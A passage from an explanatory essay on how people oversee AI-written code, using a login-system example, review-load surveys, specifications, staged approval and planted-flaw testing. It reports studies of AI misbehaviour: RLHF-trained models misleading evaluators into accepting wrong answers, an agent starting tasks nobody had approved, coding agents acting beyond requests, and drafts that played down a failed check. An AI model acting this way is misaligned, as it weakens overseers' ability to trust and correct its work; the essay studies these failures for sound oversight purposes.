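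The figures exaggerate the loss of attention if one reads them as a fall in comments per review. According to the study's monthly tables, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew by nearly two thirds, from about 366 lines to about 603, while comments on it fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. Some of the added lines may have needed little discussion, since the researchers also counted generated files and copied libraries. Reviewers would also comment less if the code were better or if a review agent had already pointed out the obvious faults. The data show that human comments have not kept pace with the amount of code, but they don't measure how many flaws reviewers missed.

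### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers about their experience at a large multinational software company where developers have wide access to AI. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code, receiving 2,590 usable responses. About 9% of those they contacted responded, and people with strong views about review may have been more likely to do so. Most questions about change over time received between 240 and 320 answers, all based on memory.

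Some of the answers concern time and others concern understanding:

| Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* | | |
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Changes that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| *Understanding* | | |
| Authors who could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
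| Extra time spent on poorly explained changes | 42% | 25% |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Missing reasoning that the reviewer needed | 31% | 33% |
| Descriptions that lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The answers about time all indicate a heavy review load. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that "I could be spending 8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews". The answers about understanding are mixed. Descriptions have improved, perhaps because AI writes them where authors used to leave them out, but more authors can't answer questions about their own work. Reviewers then need longer for each decision, because they have to reconstruct reasons that the author could once have supplied.

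It also removes a shortcut that reviewers used to take, which was to read less closely when they knew that a colleague's code usually worked. Goldman recommends that novices use track records in a similar way. One interviewee now reviews every change as closely as an intern's, because a colleague's record indicates little about code that the colleague may not have read. Another described a change in which AI had fixed one problem but broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging the change.

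These reports are better evidence about volume than about competence, because a reviewer can report a subtle error only after recognising it. Reviewers who understood less might report fewer such errors.

Some 71% of respondents agreed that their attention in review had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. This shift may be a good use of scarce time if tools reliably handle the details. It may also be a way of coping with changes too long to read. The interviews support both explanations.

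No measure of using AI to review was associated with less difficulty in keeping up. The four in five respondents who had used it reported slightly more difficulty than the rest, probably because those with the longest queues had the most reason to try it. Still, respondents who answered questions about its effects were far more likely to say that it had improved the quality and speed of their reviews than that it had harmed them.

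Developers had tried other remedies, most of which act on one part of the load formula. Blocking oversized changes reduces the number of decisions per change. Giving the reviewer more context on the author's intent reduces the minutes per decision, and assigning more people or hours adds capacity. Expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it was the remedy respondents most often placed among their two most helpful, with 27% choosing it. This moves some of the work to the author and may keep some poor changes out of the queue. These are respondents' opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether any remedy improved the results of review.

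Interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of authors who ignored their comments, whereas survey respondents said both had become less common. The researchers suggest this may be because they chose interviewees with heavy review loads, some of whom worked on older code that AI handles badly. A company's average load can therefore look manageable even when a few people have far more to review than they can handle.

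### What stable revert rates can rule out

He and colleagues looked for signs that thinner review was letting through more broken software. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Reverts undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-authored work soon after merging it. Relative to their other work, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within one or two weeks. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, but this is weak evidence about quality when approval itself has become easier.

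These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. If the company had started merging many changes that broke the product within days, engineers would have had to undo or repair more of them. The results also count against the view that most human review was preventing immediate breakage. Perhaps the review agents caught what people used to catch, the AI wrote more reliable code, or human reviewers had never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. The data don't show which explanation is right, and a company deciding how much human review to give up would need to know.

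The number of failures can also rise while the rate stays stable. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer grew about 1.4 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, more slowly than pull requests. More importantly, people revert a change only when they notice something wrong with it. A change that stored login tokens unhashed, for example, would have counted as a success in the company's figures until someone copied the database. These measures would also miss code that is hard to modify later.

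Meta's results appear even more favourable. Its RADAR system reviews and merges code changes of low to medium risk and sends riskier ones to people. It uses eligibility rules, a risk score, review by a language model and automatic checks. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that changes merged by RADAR were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents (failures in the running product) a fiftieth as often. According to DX's newsletter article *what are code reviews even for*, RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000.

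But Meta had selected these changes because they were unlikely to cause trouble. They would probably have had fewer reverts than the rest however they were reviewed, so the comparison mainly shows that the selection works. A fairer test would randomly assign similar changes to RADAR or a human reviewer. When Meta raised the permitted risk from the 25th to the 50th percentile, RADAR handled more changes without a measured loss of safety, which is more informative about how far automation can go.

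Automating the easy reviews also saves a smaller share of human time than the share of changes it handles. Suppose half of the engineer's changes take 16 minutes and half take 80, which keeps the average at 48. An automatic system that handles every short one removes half of the changes but only a sixth of the work. At eight arrivals a day, the engineer's occupied time would fall from 80% to about 67%. This reduction is still useful because delays rise steeply as a reviewer approaches full capacity. The paper reports faster reviews but leaves the longer-term effects on backlogs and the number of escaped defects for later study.

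### Whether volume comes before incomprehension

Bodkin and colleagues predict that volume will overwhelm oversight long before experts stop understanding the work. The field evidence gives considerable support to the first half of this prediction. Reviewers are under strain, though "overwhelm" is a strong word when people still review about 80% of ordinary changes in the public projects.

The second half is largely untested. To compare the two gaps, researchers would have to plant known flaws in a set of changes, ask experts to review some at their usual pace and others with as much time as they wanted, and compare the catch rates. The problem would be volume if the experts found most of the flaws when given extra time, and competence if they still missed them. None of these studies did this. They measured how much people reviewed, how long it took, how many comments they wrote and how they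 felt about it. It is well established that expert reviewers are short of time, but this doesn't show that they would understand the work if they had more.

The two gaps may also be less separate than the claim implies, because a lack of time can lead to a lack of understanding. One interviewee said that reviewers no longer have time to read the code and learn how it works. After a year of such reviews, the same engineer may need longer to judge a change, or be unable to. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that researchers there were losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research done by models. Partly for these reasons, they propose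 comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of work must explain it to an auditor.

The survey gives only weak support for this kind of decline. When Newman and colleagues asked whether review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the codebase, 43% agreed and 38% disagreed, a difference too small to be conclusive. But if the decline is real, a company can't safely wait to address competence until it has dealt with volume. Each change that an expert approves unread saves time now but adds to the code that nobody at the company understands, and the expert may have to rely on that code when judging the next change.

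## Writing a specification that the result can be checked against

Suppose the security engineer reviews the login system and finds that each link works for 24 hours. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the company wanted, and the product manager never wrote that down. The engineer can ask the manager, who hasn't thought about it, or pick a lifetime and judge the code against that. Either way, one of them is now making a decision the manager could have made in a minute before the work began. If they settle on fifteen minutes, the AI must change finished code and the engineer must review it again.

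A vague request therefore leaves the reviewer to work out what its author wanted before judging whether the AI delivered it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe a similar failure between people, in which an experienced worker misjudges what a junior colleague knows and gives too little instruction. With AI, the person making the request is often the one who knows less. The manager leaves out token storage because they have never heard of it, and the AI chooses how to store tokens without mentioning the choice. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI systems may be reluctant to challenge a request because training has inclined them to please and to follow instructions.

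Written limits can also change what the AI does. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot study of 76 paired scenarios by Qu and colleagues. Ending the prompt with a statement of what a coding agent was free to do and what was out of scope reduced the share of runs in which it acted outside the request from 17.1% to zero.

### Eight criteria for the login system

An acceptance criterion is useful if two people would agree on whether a result meets it. "Links should expire quickly" is too vague for that, but anyone can check "A link stops working fifteen minutes after the server sends it" by waiting sixteen minutes and clicking. People and AI systems often write criteria that are too subjective. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, an AI reviewer checked each specification against a list of defects, and subjective acceptance criteria were the second most common defect among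 those it flagged as serious enough to block the work.

The manager's one sentence could become these eight criteria:

| Criterion | Decision it settles | Could the manager have written it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A link stops working fifteen minutes after the server sends it | How long a link works | Yes |
| A link that has logged a customer in does not work again | Whether a link works twice | Yes |
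| The page shows the same message whether or not an address has an account | The reply to an unknown address | No, but the reason is easy to explain |
| The server sends at most five links an hour to one address | How many links a visitor may request | Probably, to protect customers' inboxes |
| After ten invalid links from one visitor, the server ignores that visitor for an hour | How many tokens a visitor may try | No, the right number depends on the token's length |
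| A link works only in the browser that requested it | Whether a link works in another browser | No, the manager sees the inconvenience but not the risk |
| Nobody can log in with tokens from a copied database | How the server stores tokens | No, but the reason is easy to explain |
| Every link leads to the shop's own site, whatever address a visitor's request contains | Where the server gets its web address | No |

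Together, these settle seven of the ten decisions that the AI originally made alone. Each describes an outcome and leaves the method to the AI. This partly answers the objection that people can't specify what they don't understand. The manager doesn't understand hashing, but knows that a thief with a copy of the database shouldn't be able to get into customers' accounts. Guidance such as OWASP's can cover dangers that the manager hasn't thought of.

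Three decisions remain open: how the server generates tokens, how long it takes to reply for known and unknown addresses, and whether the login page passes its full URL to other sites. The manager could copy OWASP's requirement for a cryptographically secure random number generator, but couldn't tell whether the code meets it, because predictable tokens can look random. A criterion for reply times needs a figure for the smallest difference an attacker can measure. The manager should assign all three decisions to the engineer by name.

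The objection is harder to answer for questions the manager could not have known to ask. One is whether to use email at all, given that NIST rejects it for this purpose. Another is what happens when software opens the link before the customer does. Stytch, a company that sells login services, warns that email security scanners click links to check for malicious sites, which can use up a single-use token. In *"Link protect" software breaks passwordless auth*, a post on Auth0's forum, a developer reports that a customer's scanner apparently did this and asks whether links could work twice. Links that work twice would fail the second criterion. A login system could meet all eight criteria and still lock out every customer whose employer uses such a scanner.

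### What written criteria can catch

Programmers can write a criterion so that a computer can test it. One common form is a scenario: given a link that has already logged a customer in, when someone opens it again, then the server rejects it. A set of such scenarios is called an executable specification.

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues from three hypotheses that companies should write executable specifications before turning to AI reviewers. The first is that an AI reviewer that sees only the code tends to miss the same errors as the AI that wrote it, because both learned from similar data and neither has a statement of intent to compare the code with. The second is that an executable specification makes a programming task analysable in advance. This draws on Cynefin, a framework that distinguishes problems experts can analyse in advance from those people understand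 only in hindsight. The third is that the defects such specifications cannot catch form a well-defined remainder, and that AI review should concentrate on part of it.

Zietsman's experiments test only the hypothesis about shared errors. Each experiment planted one bug in each of five short functions and compared AI reviewers that had no specification with scenarios aimed at the bugs. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, Claude found all of them in every run, so the experiment did not support the hypothesis. The next set of bugs broke conventions of particular trades. In a first attempt, the code's comments happened to include each convention, which in effect gave Claude a specification. With neutral comments, Claude found three of the bugs in all five runs and one in four runs, but never noticed that one function estimated interest rates by a method bond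 markets don't use.

The last experiment tested four AI systems on five bugs that were more obscure. The systems caught the bugs in 57 of 100 reviews. They missed a violated rule about hospital diagnosis codes in all 20 reviews of that bug. Claude also missed swapped fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft in all five runs and declared the wrong figures correct, while Gemini caught the swap every time.

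The scenarios caught all fifteen bugs, but whoever wrote them already knew where the bugs were. The experiments therefore show that the right criterion is a powerful check, but not how often a manager or an engineer would think to write it. Except in the accidental first attempt, no AI reviewer was given the specification, so the experiments also can't separate the benefit of having a specification from the benefit of testing against it automatically. Zietsman acknowledges that the bugs were artificial, the results are only suggestive, and the other two hypotheses are untested.

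Zietsman's classification of defects is useful even without a test, because it shows where to look when a result meets every criterion:

| Kind of defect | Example from the login system |
|---|---|
| Someone could have written a criterion but didn't | Visitors can request unlimited links |
| There are too many cases to write down | Links fail after an unusual sequence of requests and clicks |
| The defect depends on conditions in the running system | Two clicks at the same instant both succeed |
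| The defect concerns the structure of the code | The new code duplicates an existing login component |
| The specification itself is wrong | Scanners use up single-use links |

More careful writing reduces the defects in the first row. It does much less to reduce those in the last row, because a test built from a wrong specification will pass a result that has the same error.

### Reserved decisions and rejected alternatives

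Some decisions are hard to turn into criteria in advance, so a specification can instead list those that the AI must bring back to a person, such as whether to store new kinds of customer data, add a paid service or relax a criterion. In the login example, the manager might require the AI to stop and ask about the choice of browsers, since it trades security against convenience for customers who request a link on a laptop and open it on a phone.

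The author can't reserve a decision without knowing it exists, so they still need the AI's list of the decisions it made. The list is more useful if it includes the alternatives the AI rejected and why. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the AI interviews the user one question at a time before it writes a specification. It records decisions with their consequences, the discarded alternatives and an observable event that should prompt the user to reconsider. An entry for the login system might state that the server stores hashed tokens, and that the AI rejected unhashed ones because anybody with a copy of the database could use them. The manager couldn't have raised the issue but can follow the entry and show it to the engineer.

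Even a complete list helps only if someone acts on it. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, the AI noted in four tasks that a chapter's text never referred to two of its figures. The AI coordinating the work copied each note into the log, but nobody fixed the problem until Abdo and Brom noticed it while reading the chapter.

There is little field evidence on how much these records help. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners who have AI agents work from written specifications. None described a tool that presents alternative designs or records the rejected ones.

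### Approving the work in stages

A person can also approve the plan before the AI carries it out. The plan should include the interfaces, the points where the new part connects to the rest of the system. For the login system, these include what the page sends to the server and which customer records the server may read. The plan might be one page when the code would be thirty, and it is easy to change because nothing depends on it yet. If the plan has the server copy its web address from the visitor's request, the engineer can object before the AI writes any code.

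Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested an arrangement of this kind in social science. AI agents carried out empirical studies from research question to draft paper. In the unconstrained version, the agents needed no human approval at any stage and wrote their own code to prepare data and run the statistics. In the constrained version, predetermined code did that work, and a person had to approve the research question, the strategy for separating cause from correlation, and publication. The person approved the question and the strategy before seeing the final estimates, so an attractive result couldn't influence those choices.

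Both versions used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran 25 times on each of four datasets. With 80 further runs to separate the effects of the two changes, the experiment had 280 in all. Three experts, blinded to the version, rated every run. The 200 main runs gave these results:

| Result | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Question feasible with the data | 37% | 83% |
| Credible strategy for showing causation | 31% | 65% |
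| Text consistent with the results | 29% | 78% |
| Counted as a failure | 72% | 16% |

The fall from 72% to 16% overstates how much the research itself improved. When the person refused to approve a flawed study, Zhu and colleagues counted that as a success, because the flaw had not reached publication. Under that rule, a person who refused everything would have a failure rate of zero. Since 35% of constrained runs lacked a credible strategy but only 16% counted as failures, the person must have stopped at least 19 of the 100. If every defective study is counted, the failure rate is at least 35%, down from 72%. That is still a large improvement, and approval is partly meant to stop bad work, but a company that needs usable results should plan for refusals.

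How much of the improvement came from human approval is also uncertain. The 80 additional runs were split evenly among the four combinations. Four runs failed with both changes, seven with only the predetermined code, nine with only human approval, and fourteen with neither. In total, 13 of the 40 runs with approval failed, compared with 21 of the 40 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters may also not have been fully blinded, since only a constrained run could end in a human refusal. The experiment used one model, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent on each approval or whether different people would have made the same decisions.

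One of their examples shows that a flaw can pass an early stage, so the result still needs to be judged after the plan is approved. The AI proposed to measure the effect of rural health insurance in China on inflammation by comparing rural residents with urban ones. A diagnostic test showed that the two groups had been diverging before the insurance began, which undermined the comparison. Early drafts played this down, and the study went on until the person refused publication.

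An approval should name the version of the plan it covers, and any later addition should need a new approval. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, an AI agent asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. They replied with a vague request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent and added four tasks to a plan they had already approved. An AI reviewer reported that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the agent edited them and started work within two minutes. Abdo and Brom later objected and had the replacement reversed.

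People may also grow tired of approving. In another project, Abdo and Brom told the agent to carry on without asking at each step. When the AI presented eight proposed notes for future projects one at a time, they refused five. On a later project they approved all the proposed notes together, though the later notes may have been better. Abdo and Brom studied their own use of a workflow they had designed, with no comparison group, so their cases illustrate how approval can fail but don't show how often it does.

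### When the AI drafts the specification

Writing a complete specification may take as much effort as the work it describes, as Wentworth argued about precise requirements for code. In the login example, settling seven of the ten decisions saves the engineer 84 minutes, at twelve minutes per decision. The criteria save time on this review if the company can write and check them in less time than that, and they save more if it reuses them. Some of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees found that better planning reduced later rework. But in an online post that the researchers analysed, a team reported that working from specifications typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long as prompting directly. The team could not prove that the code was any better.

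Having the AI write the specification can save time. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which AI turned feature descriptions into test scenarios in under five minutes, and practitioners often reported saving a full developer-day per feature. Nearly all of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees had an agent draft the specification and a person review it. The drafts can look thorough. In student projects, *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found that 91% of the specifications committed by an AI agent had acceptance criteria, compared with 73% of those with no declared agent. The agent specifications were also longer, with a median of 677 words compared with 197.

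But the manager now has to review a specification instead of code. If the draft gives tokens 128 bits of randomness and a particular hash function, the manager can't tell whether those are good choices, any more than they could by reading the finished code. This is still some progress, because a specification is usually shorter than code, written in ordinary language and easier to change. The manager can also judge the parts that concern customers and pass the rest to the engineer.

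That benefit depends on someone reading the draft. Agarwal and colleagues found that most interviewees who used these tools but hadn't built one read specifications only in part or had other AI agents review them. If the same agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can spread to all three. An agent that wrongly assumed links should work for a day would write that into all three, and every test would pass.

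Agarwal and colleagues advise people to write or approve the acceptance criteria even when the AI produces everything else. Most of the interviewees who set or checked criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, didn't describe verification as a problem, although this doesn't prove that the practice prevented defects. The manager can make approval more demanding by writing down the outcomes they care about before seeing the draft, then looking for each one in it. Some intentions will become clear only while the AI is building, so the manager should expect to revise the criteria and approve the changes. The manager should not let the AI quietly relax a criterion that its work has failed to meet.

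### Choosing how deeply to delegate

The remaining answer to the objection about cost is that most decisions don't need a specification. Tomašev and colleagues recommend closer oversight for tasks that are hard to verify or whose effects are hard to undo, and they also list the severity of failure among the characteristics to consider. A practical rule asks three questions about a task:

- Could the company undo the harm from a mistake?
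- Would a mistake stay small, affecting few people or one part of the system?
- Can someone available carry out a check that would reveal a mistake before it does harm?

If all three answers are yes, the author can state the goal and let the AI make every decision. If one or two are no, the author should write acceptance criteria, reserve the most important decisions, ask for a list of choices and approve the plan. If all three are no, a person should make every important decision, while the AI proposes options and prepares the work.

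| Task | Can the company undo the harm? | Would a mistake stay small? | Is there a check? | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the login page | Yes | Yes | Yes, the manager can read it | The AI decides |
| Build the login system | No, the company can replace the code but can't take back stolen data | No, it affects every customer | Yes, the engineer can judge it | Criteria, reserved decisions and an approved plan |
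| Delete the accounts of customers who have left | No | No, it could affect thousands of customers | No, the records don't show reliably who has left | A person decides at each step |

The answers depend on the company as well as the task. Without an engineer, the company would have no check on token storage, and the login system would move to the strictest level. The author can also change the answers. The company can keep deleted accounts for ninety days so that it can restore them. It can begin with fifty accounts to keep any mistake small, and email those customers first to find out who still wants an account. The AI can then safely make more of the decisions.

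The rule treats the three questions as equally important, but they aren't always. An error in a drug dose may affect only one patient and still be grave enough to require a person at every step. The word "reversible" can also mislead. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, would give each delegated task a level of autonomy, scale the checking to match and make every delegation reversible, meaning that the team can hand the task back to a person. But handing the login system back to the engineer would not help a customer whose account a thief had already entered.

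## Reading the work and measuring what the reader misses

Suppose the AI has built the login system to the manager's eight criteria and returned the code with a two-page explanation. The engineer will judge how the server generates tokens, how long it takes to reply and whether the login page leaks its address. The manager has to judge the rest without being able to write any of it.

A manager who reads the work from beginning to end sees each choice before having any idea what it should have been, and a choice that comes with an explanation tends to look reasonable. Four habits make the reading more useful, although each has limits.

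### Predict, rank, ask and check

Before looking at the work, the manager can write down what the system should do in a few situations. For example, a customer might request a link, fail to see the email, request another and then find both. The criteria don't say whether the older link should still work. If the manager expects it to stop working and it doesn't, either the manager or the AI has overlooked something, and it is worth finding out which. The manager can also predict which parts of the product the change should touch, then compare that prediction with the list of changed files, which anyone can read. If a login change also alters the invoices, it is worth asking why.

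Predictions don't help with things the manager has no expectations about, such as token storage. They can also be wrong, as the manager's prediction about the reply to an unknown address would have been.

The order of reading matters because the reviewer may run out of time. An engineer who has 48 minutes for a system that needs two hours can properly judge only four of its ten decisions. The engineer can choose them by asking what would happen if each part were wrong and nobody noticed for a year. Badly stored login tokens could let a thief into customers' accounts, which is worse than the annoyance of a badly worded email. Starting with the parts that could do the most harm leaves the less serious ones for when the engineer is tired. This method can miss a serious error in a part that looks harmless. For example, a line that records page addresses for visitor statistics might copy login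 tokens into a file that the whole company can read.

When a choice is unfamiliar, the reader can ask the AI why it made that choice and what would go wrong otherwise. Suppose the code keeps customers logged in for ninety days, and the AI explains that people usually shop from their own computers. The manager knows that many of this shop's customers are teachers who order from shared computers at school, and so can tell without reading the code that the reason doesn't hold for this shop. But the AI can give a persuasive reason for a bad choice. It may also have come up with the reason only when asked, and then the reason reveals little about how it made the choice.

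The manager should therefore check important reasons against a source other than the AI, such as OWASP's guidance, the manual for the email service or the engineer. A second conversation with the same model is a poor substitute, since it may repeat the mistake. If the AI cites a page, the manager should open it, because the page may not exist or may recommend something else. These checks can expose a false or outdated reason, but they can't show that the code does what the reason describes. For example, OWASP's guidance confirms that the server should send the same reply to everyone, but it takes a trial, or someone who reads the code, to confirm that this server does so.

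The evidence for these habits is indirect. The controlled studies measured how people review and what they learn, but none tested whether this procedure helps a reviewer find more flaws.

### Automation bias and tidy code

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, by the software engineering researcher Spinellis, describes both in code review. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts a mistake in the system's output, such as a duplicated routine. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to notice that something is missing, such as a test. Asking for reasons helps much more with errors of commission, because an omission leaves no line of code to ask about. A reviewer who reads only what is there may never wonder why nothing limits the number of login attempts. They are more likely to notice if they bring their own list of what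 to look for, made from the criteria, their predictions and outside guidance.

Spinellis also argues that reviewing lacks a safeguard that writing has. Programmers who don't understand an unfamiliar system usually find out when they try to change it and fail, but reviewers can approve a change they wrongly believe they understand, and nothing corrects them. Psychologists call this common mistake the illusion of explanatory depth, and they first studied it by testing how well students could explain devices such as can openers and photocopiers. Reviewers can test their own understanding by closing the code and writing out what it does, for example from a customer's click to the moment the customer is logged in. Any gap in the account shows where to read again, but a complete account doesn't show that the design is sound, since a reviewer can understand a flawed design.

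Polished code can mislead a reviewer. Osmani (2026) observes in *Comprehension Debt* that AI-written code is often well formatted and superficially correct, and that these signs have traditionally made reviewers confident enough to merge a change. Tidiness was some evidence of soundness when it took effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that human programmers' code was tidy 80% of the time when it was sound and 20% of the time when it was flawed. Sound code was then four times as likely to be tidy, so tidiness gave a reviewer some reason for confidence. If an AI writes tidy code 95% of the time whether or not the code is sound, tidiness is no longer evidence of soundness, and a reviewer who still relies on it will trust flawed code without good reason.

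Spinellis and Osmani argue from psychology and experience with software, and neither measures how often polish deceives a reviewer.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make wrong answers more convincing by comparing small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

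The reading models learned from people's ratings, either of similar answers or of chatbot replies in general. The researchers had too few ratings of programs to train the programming model this way, so they rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

After training, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The evaluators' own accuracy fell:

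| Task and training signal | Evaluators' wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, ratings of chatbot replies | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

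In the first version of the reading task, the evaluators ended up being wrong more than half of the time, which is worse than chance. Laziness doesn't explain the decline, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on earlier ones.

Wen and colleagues looked at how the wrong answers misled evaluators. The trained reading models' arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found their invented evidence more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its error was easy to spot.

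Later work casts serious doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training a model to win human approval gives it an incentive to mislead people.

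The rise in accepted errors is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. The figures from before the training depend less on the disputed setup and are still worrying. The student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it, yet they accepted about three in ten wrong programs. That figure covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, which were probably the harder ones. We would need a new study to find out how often people accept wrong programs from today's much stronger models.

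### Whether reviewers look harder at AI code

More time is an obvious remedy, and reviewers seem to take it when they believe an AI wrote the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage was labelled for some participants but not for others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from any difference in the code.

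Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The difference was negligible for simple passages but reached 15 seconds, or 60%, for one passage of 25 lines. However, their eyes made jumps of about the same length whether or not a passage had a label. Short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming. Khojah and colleagues therefore concluded that reviewers took more time without being more thorough, although many reviewers said they had been more thorough.

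This conclusion depends on treating the length of eye movements as a measure of thoroughness. Reviewers may have thought harder about each point they looked at, and Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which time spent looking at faulty code correlated with the number of bugs found. They planted faults in their own files to make the task realistic but did not measure whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra seconds helped.

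Expectations also affected what people looked for. Twelve participants judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Either expectation can distract a reviewer from the actual flaw. Most participants said they generally read from top to bottom and followed calls to other functions as they met them, so the code at the start of the file gets the freshest attention.

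Seven participants treated the prompt as a requirement and compared the code with it. One of them found a mismatch and asked whether the author had intended what the code did. This is a good reason to keep the original prompt with the finished work.

### What the reviewer needs to know

Extra time helps only reviewers who know how to use it, and relying on AI may affect how people learn this. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two programming tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

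Developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest difference was in debugging, the ability to find and diagnose errors, which reviewers particularly need. This is probably because the median developer without AI ran into three errors while working and had to resolve them, compared with only one error for the median developer with AI.

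Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so general programming experience doesn't seem to remove the effect of using AI on learning a new library.

How people used the assistant may matter as much as whether they had it. Four developers who left all of the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The results fit the advice to ask for reasons but don't establish that asking improves understanding. The experiment also lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, so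 it doesn't show what happens to a reviewer's skills over a year.

A reviewer who has already worked on the same problem can judge AI work much better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) arranged such reviews using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. They gave AI agents the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to run the model and further computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

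Someone judging by visible effort might have been more generous, since the agents had completed all the engineering, run hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. The reviewers objected to the reasoning. One agent was looking for signals inside a model that would reveal when new data differed from the data the model was trained on. It tested a few, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The reviewer of the other paper complained that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the five main traits it studied.

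A careful outsider might have raised both objections by asking how the agent chose its cases and how many others it had tried. Other objections, such as the complaint that the first paper offered only a fraction of what earlier work had achieved, required knowledge of the field. The experts could also tell which faults were fatal. AI-written reviews had mentioned many of the same faults, but listed them among so many minor ones that the agents gave them all similar weight.

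This evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach because they had answered the same questions themselves. Such reviews would also be hard to do routinely, since each took days and required someone who had spent months on the question. Reviewers with expertise only in the general field are less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

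### Measuring the catch rate with planted flaws

A company can't learn from these studies what share of flaws its own reviewers miss. It can estimate this by planting flaws, a method that software testers call error seeding. Someone other than the reviewer inserts twenty flaws into copies of recent changes and keeps a list of them. The reviewer examines the copies at their usual pace, without knowing where the flaws are. Some of the copies should contain no planted flaws, and the company must make sure that no altered copy reaches the product.

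If the reviewer finds 12 of the 20 planted flaws, the catch rate is 60%. Suppose the reviewer also reports nine real flaws that were already in the changes, and the engineer confirms them. If the reviewer catches real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, then:

*real flaws in all = real flaws found ÷ catch rate = 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15*

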